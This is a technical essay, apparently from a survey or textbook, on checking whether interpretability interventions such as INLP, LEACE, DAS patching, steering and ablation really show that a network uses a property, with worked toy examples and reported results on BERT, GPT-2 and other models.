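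Davide and Collovà argue that the correct-word condition answers the objection about dose, because it changed 12 answers and corrected none. But removing the direction for the correct word usually stops the model from saying that word. In a separate check, doing so eliminated the word from 99 of 116 answers that had contained it, so this condition would produce almost no corrections at any dose. A better control would be to remove the direction for another word that is active in the prompt, such as the name of a different city mentioned there, using cases in which this changes about as many answers as removing the direction for the false word does.

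Davide and Collovà also removed the direction of a linear probe that told true premises from false ones with up to 77 per cent accuracy. This corrected none of the 25 answers, and they conclude that the probe's direction has no causal role in the falsehood. But the removal changed only three answers, as few as the unrelated word did, and they removed the direction from layers where the probe's accuracy was about 61 per cent. Without a comparison at an equal dose and at the layer where the probe works best, we can't tell whether the model doesn't use the direction or the intervention was too weak.

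## Did the intervention remove only the intended property?

Subjects often come early in English sentences, so a direction that separates subjects from other words tends to separate early words from late ones too. Removing that direction also removes information about position. If the network then predicts words less accurately, the cause may be the loss of information about position rather than about grammar. Removing a random direction doesn't control for this, because a random direction contains very little information about either property.

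Suppose each word has a vector (s, p), where s is +1 for subjects and −1 for other words, and p is +1 in the first half of the sentence and −1 in the second. Half of the words are subjects, and 80 per cent of subjects but only 20 per cent of other words are in the first half. The average vector is then (1, 0.6) for subjects and (−1, −0.6) for other words. Projecting out the direction between these averages changes the vector of a subject in the first half from (1, 1) to (−0.18, 0.29). A later layer that reads only p receives 0.29 instead of 1, so the projection changes the network's output even though the network never used s.

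### Giving the labels back

Elazar and colleagues added a restoration test to amnesic probing to check for this problem. After removing a property, they attach 32 extra numbers to each vector, with a different learned set for each value of the property, and retrain the output layer while the rest of the network stays fixed. If accuracy returns to normal, losing the property is enough to explain the drop. If it doesn't, the intervention must have also removed something else.

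With the target word visible, accuracy was originally 94.12 per cent. After removal, restoring the labels brought it back to 73.78 per cent for dependency labels, 92.68 for fine part of speech and 97.26 for coarse part of speech. Full recovery should mean about 97 to 98 per cent, because adding the labels and retraining improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed. By that standard, dependency labels fell short by about 24 points and fine part of speech by about 5.

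When the target word was hidden, restoring dependency labels brought accuracy to only 20.46 per cent, compared with 56.98 per cent originally. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) had removed the entire vector in this case, so the retrained layer reached 20.46 per cent from the labels alone. Restoring coarse part-of-speech labels raised accuracy to 66.49 per cent, well above the original, because the true labels gave BERT information about the hidden word that it previously had to infer. This extra information could hide the loss of other information.

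Retraining can also repair damage to a correlated property. In the example above, the second entry after projection is 0.74p − 0.44s. A retrained layer that receives the true value of s can cancel the second term and recover p exactly. Accuracy would then return in full even though the network had only ever used position, so a successful restoration test is less informative than a failed one. Retraining with shuffled labels measures how much recovery comes from retraining alone, but it wouldn't reveal this error, because the layer needs the true labels to reconstruct p.

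### Measuring completeness and selectivity

The altered activations can also be examined directly. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, do this with validation probes, which they train separately from the probes that guide the intervention. A validation probe gives a probability for each value of a property. To compare two such distributions, they use the total variation distance,

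δ(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They then define three scores:

- Completeness is C = 1 − δ(after, target) if the intervention sets the property to a new value, where the target distribution gives that value a probability of 1. If the intervention erases a property with k values, C = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] × δ(after, uniform), where the uniform distribution makes all values equally likely.
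- Intervention selectivity is S = 1 − δ(after, before)/m, calculated for a property that should stay the same. Here m is the largest distance that was possible from the original distribution.
- Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, R = 2CS/(C + S). It is low if either score is low, so an intervention that changes nothing gets no credit for its perfect selectivity.

In the sentence "the boy with the keys [verb] the door", an intervention might try to make the subject plural. If the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the probe for the number of "keys" moves from 0.8 plural to 0.5, the distance is 0.3 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625, and reliability is 0.74. If the intervention instead tries to erase the subject's number and the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8, that is 0.3 away from 50:50, so completeness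 is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

Canby and colleagues applied these scores to BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs in sentences from Wikipedia. The intervention was meant to change the grammatical number of the subject while preserving that of the noun just before the verb, when that noun was not the subject. They trained the validation probes on data in which the two properties were independent, so that neither probe could succeed by using the other property. They left the properties correlated in the data for the intervention probes, since researchers often can't remove such a correlation in practice.

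They compared six methods. INLP and RLACE erase the property. RLACE searches for a small subspace whose removal leaves even the best linear probe unable to predict the property. AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers but moves each vector to the chosen side of the classifiers' boundaries. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack come from research on adversarial attacks. They change the vector within a fixed limit so that a nonlinear probe predicts the chosen value. The table shows scores in the final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

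| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets a value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets a value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Sets a value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Sets a value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The three adversarial methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The two erasure methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

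### Why setting a value scored better than erasing it

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the gap between them probably arises because AlterRep sets the property while INLP erases it. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is erasure itself. Changing "boy" to plural gives "boys", so the altered vector should resemble one that BERT computes for a real sentence. But no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. The validation probes were trained only on ordinary activations, so they may respond unpredictably to an erased one.

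If this explanation is right, the low completeness scores are also hard to interpret. They could mean that information about number remains, or just that the probe's output is arbitrary for vectors unlike those it was trained on. About 70 per cent of the subjects in the test set are singular, and if the probe defaulted to this rate for every erased vector, completeness would be only 0.60, even though a constant output carries no information about the subject. Canby and colleagues defend the 50:50 target by arguing that neither BERT nor the validation probe was trained on erased vectors, so there is no reason for either to default to the base rate. Checking whether the probe's output still varies with the true number would help distinguish the two explanations.

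They also report that more reliable interventions generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. This is weaker support for the scores than it seems, because setting grammatical number and erasing it have different maximum effects. Before any intervention, BERT chose the right form 98.62 per cent of the time. Setting the wrong number perfectly should make it choose the wrong form every time, and AlterRep came close to this at most of the strengths. Erasing number perfectly should only make BERT guess, which would leave its accuracy at 50 per cent, or about 70 per cent if it always guessed singular.

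The selectivity scores cover only one other property, and about 83 per cent of the test sentences lack the kind of noun needed to measure it. A method could preserve that noun's number while damaging tense or word position. The experiment also used only one small model and one task, so the results support setting a property's value over erasing the property with INLP or RLACE in this case, but they don't show that erasure always works badly. Testing whether a network can do without a property still requires some form of erasure, because setting a new value tests sufficiency.

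### Mean projection and LEACE

INLP needs many rounds because each round removes only the directions its classifiers find and may leave other usable ones behind. *LEACE* (2023) proves that erasure is finished, meaning no linear classifier can predict the property better than a constant guess, if and only if all classes have the same average vector. The proof covers convex losses, which include the usual training objectives for linear classifiers. With such a loss, a linear classifier's average loss can't be lower than it would be if we replaced every vector with the average for its class. If those averages are all the same, the classifier would give the same output for every class, so it can't do better than a constant guess.

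Removing the directions along which the class averages differ is enough to hide a property from linear probes, and k classes have at most k − 1 independent directions of this kind. Mean projection removes them in one step. It computes, for each class, the difference between the class average and the average of all other vectors, then projects out the resulting directions.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

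h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions that separate the classes after this rescaling, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. In the example with subjects and position, LEACE moves the vectors by a mean squared distance of 1.36, compared with 1.53 for mean projection.

*LEACE* also repeats amnesic probing on BERT for coarse part of speech, using both INLP and LEACE to remove the property. Twenty rounds of INLP lowered the rank of the activations by 360, yet a classifier could still do better than guessing the majority class. LEACE lowered the rank by 17. INLP had its largest effect in layer 6 and LEACE in layer 11, so the method of removal changed which layer seemed most important.

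In a larger experiment, "LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" erased part of speech from the input to every layer of several language models and compared LEACE with SAL, an earlier method that also makes the class averages equal but doesn't adjust for correlations between features. LLaMA-7B's prediction loss was 0.69 bits per byte both without erasure and after random erasure. LEACE raised it to 1.73 and SAL to 3.24, worse than predicting tokens from their frequency alone (2.90). Both methods remove all linearly readable information about part of speech from the data used to fit them, so more than half of SAL's effect was probably damage to other information. A study that used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

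### What changed when researchers repeated amnesic probing

The 2025 reproduction by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared INLP, mean projection and LEACE on the same three properties of BERT. The table gives their results with the target word visible. Excess effects over random removal are in percentage points, and accuracy after the restoration test is in per cent.

| | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
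|---|---|---|---|
| Directions removed: INLP | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| Directions removed: mean projection or LEACE | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Excess effect: INLP | −4.1 | −9.7 | 17.3 |
| Excess effect: mean projection | 14.5 | 28.5 | 7.2 |
| Excess effect: LEACE | 6.9 | 23.1 | 3.8 |
| Restored accuracy: INLP | 87.1 | 92.2 | 96.6 |
| Restored accuracy: mean projection | 96.8 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Restored accuracy: LEACE | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

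All three properties, including the two that failed with INLP, pass the random control with either of the newer methods. They also pass when the target word is hidden. The evidence is strongest for fine part of speech, where the excess over the random control is more than 20 points with both methods and accuracy remains far above its floor.

For coarse part of speech, the conclusion stays the same, but the estimated effect shrinks from 17.3 points with INLP to 7.2 or 3.8 with mean projection or LEACE. After either of these, a new linear probe did worse than always guessing the most common class, so INLP's larger effect can't be due to more thorough removal of linearly readable information. The extra effect probably came from other information that INLP removed with its 240 directions, although some of it could come from removing traces of part of speech that only a nonlinear probe would find.

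The two newer methods also differ in the size of their effects. For dependency labels, a new probe reached 14.33 per cent accuracy after either method, yet mean projection's excess effect was twice that of LEACE. At least part of mean projection's effect for these labels may therefore be unnecessary damage. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues describe the two methods as highly comparable, which is fair for the verdicts but not for the effect sizes. The figures come from single runs, and the cosines discussed earlier show that the random removals disturbed the vectors somewhat less than the targeted ones did.

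The restoration results also favour the newer methods, but only the final accuracies are informative. To attach the labels, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to change BERT's output layer, which alone greatly lowered accuracy. For example, after LEACE removed dependency labels, accuracy was 86.82 per cent with the original layer but 0.11 per cent with the changed layer. Accuracy rose to 96.58 per cent after they restored the labels, but most of that rise can't be credited to the labels.

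### Why a probe picks up correlated features

Removing fewer directions doesn't help if those directions themselves mix several properties. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can mix properties even under ideal conditions, where the property and the task have separate entries in the vector and the property's own entries are enough to predict it perfectly. Their probe maximises the margin, which is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training points. It will still use the task's entries if these also predict the property for those points.

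For example, suppose s can now take larger values, and the training set has subjects at (1, 1) and (3, −1) and other words at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first entry alone classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. But a probe that weights the two entries equally has a margin of 1.41, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which the first entry separates least, are further apart along the diagonal. The probe with the largest margin therefore uses position as much as grammar, although position doesn't improve its accuracy. The argument applies closely to amnesic probing, since the classifiers Elazar and colleagues used for INLP were linear support vector machines, which are based on maximising the margin.

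When INLP removes such a direction, it mixes the property with the task's features, and later rounds can't undo this. Kumar and colleagues tested the consequences on classifiers they had trained not to use the property. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, a task in which words such as "never" and "nobody" often correlate with the answer. To stop it from relying on these words, they trained it on examples that all had the same value for negation. Removing negation with INLP should then not have affected its accuracy.

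Accuracy fell to chance whenever negation was correlated with the answer in the data given to INLP. On two tasks with tweets, removing the author's gender or race reduced accuracy to below 60 per cent when that attribute was correlated with the answer. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that all these classifiers used the removed property. A random control would probably not have prevented this mistake, because INLP removes only one direction per round for a two-valued property, and removing equally few random directions from a large vector usually has little effect on accuracy.

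Stopping INLP early doesn't reliably solve the problem. In an artificial task, a classifier had to detect number words, and sentence length was correlated with their presence. When Kumar and colleagues stopped INLP as soon as accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length altered the classifier's output probability by about 25 percentage points. The classifier depended more on length than it had before the removal.

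### Can newer methods separate correlated properties?

LEACE avoids one part of this problem because it uses class averages, so it doesn't depend on where a probe places its boundary. But if grammatical subjects usually come early in a sentence, their average position differs from that of other words, and LEACE has to remove this difference too.

Another method, SPLINCE, tries to preserve information about the task. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), LEACE requires the altered vectors to have zero covariance with the property, and SPLINCE also requires their covariance with the task to stay the same. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes task-conditional LEACE, which removes only the differences that remain among examples with the same task label.

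To compare these methods, we return to the first example and treat position as the task. The table shows the value of the position entry after each method.

| Method | Early subject | Late subject | Early other word | Late other word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Mean projection | 0.29 | −1.18 | 1.18 | −0.29 |
| LEACE | 0.40 | −1.60 | 1.60 | −0.40 |
| SPLINCE | 0.63 | −2.50 | 2.50 | −0.63 |
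| Task-conditional LEACE | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all distort position, and they leave the subject distinguishable from other words in the same position. After LEACE, for instance, early subjects have a value of 0.40 and other early words have 1.60. SPLINCE preserves the overall covariance with position by weakening the signal for typical words and exaggerating it for unusual ones.

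Task-conditional LEACE leaves position intact, so a layer that uses only position would correctly show no effect. However, a probe can still identify subjects with 80 per cent accuracy by labelling every early word a subject, so an ordinary probe would make the removal look incomplete.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for two-valued labels. In the example, suppose an eraser gives subjects and other words the same average within each position. Subjects are 60 percentage points more likely to come early, so the overall averages for subjects and other words differ by 0.6 times the difference between the early and late averages. The overall averages can match only if the early and late averages are equal, and then no linear signal about position remains.

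Their experiments concern the privacy of image data, not whether a network uses a property. They tested four vision models on 85 pairs of facial attributes, and in every model the erased attribute could still be decoded within task groups after LEACE. In chest X-rays where having a chest tube was strongly associated with a collapsed lung, task-conditional LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost.

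Removing only what is specific to the property seems better for testing use, but it requires labels for every correlated property that might matter. Researchers can achieve something similar by balancing the data before fitting the eraser. If subjects and other words were equally likely to come early, their averages would differ only in s, and even mean projection would leave p unchanged. Neither approach protects a property that nobody thought to label. To look for such damage, Kumar and colleagues recommend applying the removal method to a classifier known not to use the property and checking that its behaviour stays the same.

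## Can an intervention produce an effect along a path the network does not normally use?

An intervention that leaves every correlated property unchanged can still mislead if it puts the activations into a state that no input produces. The later layers still compute an output from that state, so a patch or steering vector can change the answer through a connection that carries no information in normal use. Random controls do little to rule this out, because a random direction seldom activates such a connection.

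### How two idle directions can have a joint effect

Suppose an early part of a language model computes whether the subject is plural, and the residual stream carries the result, r, to a late part that selects the verb. r is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. A component between the two parts has two activations, a and b. a is also +1 or −1 depending on the subject, but no later layer uses it. b is zero on every input, but a later layer would respond if it changed. The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals 2r + 4b, so it is normally 2 for plural subjects and −2 for singular ones.

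A researcher patches this component from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject. To patch along a single direction v of length one, the researcher replaces only the part of the activation that lies along v:

h′ = h(target) + [(h(source) − h(target))·v] v.

Since r bypasses the component, it stays at −1 throughout.

| Intervention on the singular sentence | (a, b) afterwards | Logit difference |
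|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | −2 |
| Patch a only | (1, 0) | −2 |
| Patch b only | (−1, 0) | −2 |
| Patch the whole component | (1, 0) | −2 |
| Patch along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Project out the diagonal | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

Patching along the diagonal makes the model choose "are" exactly as confidently as it would for a real plural subject, although patching the whole component has no effect. The two sentences differ in a, and patching along the diagonal changes b by half that difference. The resulting activation, (0, 1), is at right angles to both original activations, and no sentence produces it. Projecting out the diagonal also has an effect, so ablation can mislead in the same way.

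Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction like a "causally disconnected" and one like b "dormant". They prove that mixing the two equally gives the largest effect. If v is at an angle α to the disconnected direction, the change along the dormant one is the difference in a multiplied by cos α sin α, a factor of at most one half. For a random direction in d dimensions, the cosines of its angles to the two directions are each typically about 1/√d in size, so their product is about 1/d. In a component with 3,072 activations, the equal mix would have roughly 1,500 times the effect of a typical random direction.

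A probe is unlikely to give b much weight, since b never varies. The risk is greatest when researchers find a direction by searching for one that changes the output.

### The experiment on GPT-2

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a search of this kind, trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as if the property had changed. Makelov and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. Earlier research had found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that three heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP module in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

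They trained one direction in the hidden activations of that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. A matrix converts the MLP's 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the rest of the network. They therefore split the MLP direction into a connected part, which affects the output, and a disconnected part, which does not. Every direction in the residual stream is connected to something later in the network, so for that direction they defined the connected part as the part that the three later heads read.

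The table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names, as a percentage of its normal value. A value above 100 per cent means the wrong name has the higher logit on average. "Flipped" is the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name after the patch.

| Patch | MLP: fall | MLP: flipped | Residual stream: fall | Residual stream: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
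| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP results resemble the two-dimensional example. Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The two parts of the learned direction had lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to the equal mixture the theory predicts. The direction also generalised to names, places, objects and a sentence pattern that were not in its training data. In the residual stream, by contrast, the effect remains large even with the disconnected part removed or the whole activation patched.

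Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a learned direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the connected part or the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. This may explain why researchers can change a fact with a simple edit to an MLP's output matrix, even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. In layers 20 to 35, these edits closely resembled an intervention along one direction, and that intervention almost completely failed without its disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

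### Is this an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree about the geometry and expect such directions to be common, but regard them as facts about how networks represent information.

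Researchers disagree about whether removing the disconnected part of a direction is a fair test. Activations naturally vary in ways that do not affect later layers, so a good direction may include some of that variation. Wu and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. Both sides accept that the third entry carries the input to the output. Patching it from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But the connected part of that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the full effect, so the test would reject the right direction.

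The 20 per cent figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a vector of length one, and rescaling the connected part to that length gives the full effect, an output of 5, so the right direction passes. Wu and colleagues say instead that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. The rescaled test isn't informative in this network either. Because there is only one output, all directions that have a connected part share the same one after rescaling, so the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes too. In GPT-2 the connected part can vary over 768 dimensions, and the test did distinguish the two learned directions.

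The two groups also disagree about whether the MLP effect is large enough to mislead. Wu and colleagues consider a flip rate of 4.2 per cent a failure to find any relevant structure, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6 per cent of the prompts right. They add that a percentage fall in logit difference can look large when little has changed. For example, the logit difference falls by about 50 per cent if the right answer's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2's normal logit difference is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7 per cent divides the odds of the right name by about five. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, since several components contribute to the answer and three effects of this size would change it.

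The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the model return the answer from the source prompt, and many directions might do that. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new test prompts.

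When Wu and colleagues repeated that experiment, they got flip rates of about 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream. Both groups therefore conclude that the residual stream carries the order of the names and that the MLP contributes little. They disagree about patches that work through a normally silent connection. Makelov and colleagues think such a patch gives a false account of how the network does the task, while Wu and colleagues think a well-supported case would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure. An effect through such a connection can't establish causal use, whether or not we call it an illusion. The disagreement may have narrowed, since Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

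Makelov and colleagues discuss another possible explanation, that the MLP might contain two real signals about the order of the names that normally cancel each other out. In the two-dimensional example, we can describe a change in a as equal changes along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), which push b in opposite directions. Patching the whole component preserves this balance, but patching only one diagonal disturbs it. We can't tell from the geometry alone whether to describe the component as inactive or as balanced.

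Their best evidence against cancelling signals comes from an MLP with random weights. They ran DAS on this MLP's activations and added the resulting change in its output to the trained MLP's output. The direction DAS found lowered the logit difference even more than the direction from the trained MLP. An MLP with random weights can't have learned to send two cancelling signals, so DAS can succeed at this location whatever the MLP has learned.

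### Why steering alone does not show use

Steering can produce such an effect even more easily than patching, because the vector doesn't have to correspond to any difference between real inputs. In the example, adding 1 to b changes "is" to "are", although b is always zero in ordinary use. Changing b is therefore sufficient to change the verb, but the network doesn't normally use b to choose it. Measuring b on ordinary sentences would reveal this, because b is zero whether the subject is singular or plural. Projecting b out would also reveal it, because the output wouldn't change.

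For a property with two values, a natural unit for the size of a push is the distance between the two groups' average activations along the direction. If the output changes only after a push of several units, later layers may be responding to activations they never normally receive. But a normal value along the tested direction doesn't rule this out. The patch along the diagonal gives the singular sentence exactly the value the plural one has on that diagonal, but it moves b outside its usual range.

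Researchers should therefore also examine what later layers receive. Makelov and colleagues measured the MLP's output along the direction that most affects which name the later heads attend to. This measurement differed little between the two name orders before the patch, but afterwards it differed strongly and in the opposite direction.

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) both steered along and ablated the same direction. At each layer of two small models, Srivastav took the principal component that best separated sentences in two languages and measured the average distance between the languages along it. In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding a vector along this component, five times as long as that distance, at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in replies to English prompts from 0 to 0.994. Random vectors of the same length raised it only to 0.027.

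Steering Chinese prompts towards English worked in the middle layers, but ablating the component in early or middle layers left the Chinese share of the model's replies to Chinese prompts unchanged from its normal 0.890. Ablation at the last layer, 24, lowered the share to 0.176. In Llama-3.2-1B, ablation at the last layer lowered it from 0.934 to 0.26. Srivastav suggests that the models encode language with some redundancy, which could explain why ablation in earlier layers had no effect.

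The evidence that Qwen uses this direction is strongest at layer 24, the last layer, where a push within the natural range and an ablation both change the language. Adding five times the distance between languages moves an average English activation past the average Chinese one by four times that distance. Srivastav lists good results at layers 17 to 20 with two or three times the distance, but at layer 24 half the distance was enough to produce a Chinese share of 0.981 with little repetition. For practical steering, Srivastav prefers layers 17 to 23, because steering at layer 24 easily makes the text repetitive. That sensitivity is also a reason to be cautious about the ablation result, since the random vectors were a control for steering but not for ablation.

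Researchers often validate a probe for monitoring a model by checking that it detects the behaviour and that steering along its direction changes the behaviour. A 2026 proposal adds ablation as a third check. The procedure first computes the difference between the average activations for examples with and without the behaviour. It then computes a second version after removing the main direction of variation within each group, which may reflect something else, such as formality or length. If the cosine between the two versions is at least 0.80, the procedure ablates the original direction, and otherwise it ablates the second. It raises an alarm unless the ablation changes the behaviour in the expected direction and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change excludes zero.

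The proposal was tried on refusal and sycophancy in four model families. In 17 of 22 cases, it found a direction whose removal changed the behaviour, and in the other 5 it gave a warning. In Gemma-2, removing the original refusal direction increased refusals by 3 percentage points, while removing the second version reduced them by 17 points. Steering worked in every setting, so it would not have revealed this difference. The 22 cases are not an independent test because they were also used to choose the threshold of 0.80.

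Agreement between steering and ablation is better evidence than steering alone, but the diagonal in the two-dimensional example would pass both tests. If a researcher found the direction by optimising its effect on the output, patching the direction's connected part and patching the whole component can help reveal a dormant path.

### Does the method also succeed on an untrained network?

A network with random weights has not learned the task, so it has no learned mechanism for a method to find. If the method still reports one, it must be partly creating the effect it is supposed to detect.

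*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for interchange interventions, which test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm by patching part of an activation from one input into another. For example, if one step of the algorithm decides whether two inputs are equal, swapping the network's encoding of that step should change the output as the algorithm predicts. Interchange accuracy is the share of test cases in which the output matches the algorithm's prediction.

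DAS looks for the encoding by rotating the activation space, swapping some of the rotated coordinates and rotating back. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can also find nonlinear encodings. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an arbitrarily complex map of this kind can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that some activation at each layer can produce each possible output. A flexible enough map can then convert every swapped set of coordinates into an activation that gives the required answer.

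The proof guarantees only that such a map exists, but the experiments show that researchers can learn one in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. In one task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were of the same kind, meaning that the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. The most complex maps reached an interchange accuracy of over 80 per cent in a small untrained network. The researchers also tested a version of the John-and-Mary task on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was nearly perfect in untrained models of every size. Maps also matched the algorithm to trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

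The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map had nearly perfect interchange accuracy throughout training, even before the first step, so its score did not depend on whether the model had learned anything. The linear map's accuracy followed the model's own much more closely and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. This gives some support to using linear methods, but the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that the map may also learn part of the task itself.

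A researcher can therefore repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the network and report both scores, and can also test on a different kind of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map's interchange accuracy was low, which suggests that the map had learned something about particular names instead of a general mechanism. Ablating an ordinary probe's direction carries less of this risk, because the probe's training doesn't use the network's output and so doesn't select a direction for its effect on that output.

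A method can correctly find no effect in a completely untrained network and still find a dormant path in the trained one, because the untrained network lacks the later heads that would respond to the dormant direction. Randomising only the component under test avoids this problem, since the rest of the network stays trained. This control showed that DAS was finding a dormant path in the layer 8 MLP.

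## Is the damage confined to the task that needs the property?

A network may rely on a direction for almost everything it does. Removing that direction would ruin subject-verb agreement, but it would also ruin arithmetic and translation, so the failure at agreement would be poor evidence that the direction carries the subject's number. Researchers who want to show that a direction carries a particular property therefore also measure the damage on tasks that shouldn't need that property.

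### The specificity contrast

The specificity contrast is the effect on the task that should need the property minus the effect on a comparison task:

S = E(target) − E(comparison).

If removing the subject's grammatical number lowers the log-probability of the correct verb by 0.8 and the log-probability of the correct answer to a sum by 0.1, S is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

A positive contrast doesn't establish specificity, because some tasks break more easily than others. If any disturbance of this size lowers performance by about 0.6 on agreement and 0.1 on sums, a random direction already has a contrast of 0.5. Researchers should calculate S for every control intervention and compare the tested contrast with the null distribution these values form. The tested contrast minus the controls' average contrast is 0.2 here. This difference equals the excess effect on the target task minus the excess effect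 on the comparison task.

The comparison can be another task, ordinary text, or another property of the same input. Another task is informative only if the network can do it and doesn't need the property for it.

With ordinary text, researchers measure KL divergence from the normal output or the rise in perplexity, which is

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(actual next token)).

Perplexity can hide severe damage that occurs rarely. An extra loss of 1 on one token in a hundred raises the average loss by 0.01 and perplexity by about 1 per cent. Improvements on some tokens can also offset damage on others, although both would raise KL divergence. Ordinary text also usually involves the property. Most English sentences contain a verb that agrees with its subject, so removing grammatical number should raise perplexity somewhat if the network uses it.

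The two prompts are most alike when they ask about different properties of the same input. For example, a researcher can change the country that a network associates with Paris, then ask the network which language people speak in Paris. Like intervention selectivity, this measures whether the intervention affects other properties, but it uses the network's output instead of probes.

### A large effect that failed the specificity test

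Huang applied the same logic to attention heads instead of directions, using GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The target task was copying. The model was given four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to produce the fourth. The comparison task was adding two numbers between 1 and 20. Each task had 200 examples.

Huang zeroed each head's output in turn on half of the copying examples, picked the five heads whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the correct word, and measured their effects on the other half. Using the same examples for both steps would have favoured heads that happened to matter for those examples. The table gives average effects per head in nats (natural-log units).

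| | Effect on copying | Contrast with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.139 |
| Random sets of five heads, average | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| Random sets, 5th to 95th percentile | −0.033 to 0.113 | −0.130 to 0.163 |
| p-value against random sets | 0.001 | 0.078 |

An effect of 0.412 nats divides the probability of the right word by about 1.5. None of the 1,000 random sets, or the 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the selected heads, had an effect that large. But the contrast with arithmetic fell within the range of the random sets. Huang had committed in advance to one larger run, with 500 examples per task. In that run, the selected heads again had a larger effect on copying than both controls (p = 0.001), but the contrast with arithmetic fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

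In the first run, intervening on the heads also lowered the log-probability of the right sum by 0.273 nats (the copying effect minus the contrast). That is two-thirds as much as it lowered the log-probability of the right word. An effect on both tasks is plausible, since four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and most of the network's later computation can depend on those layers' output.

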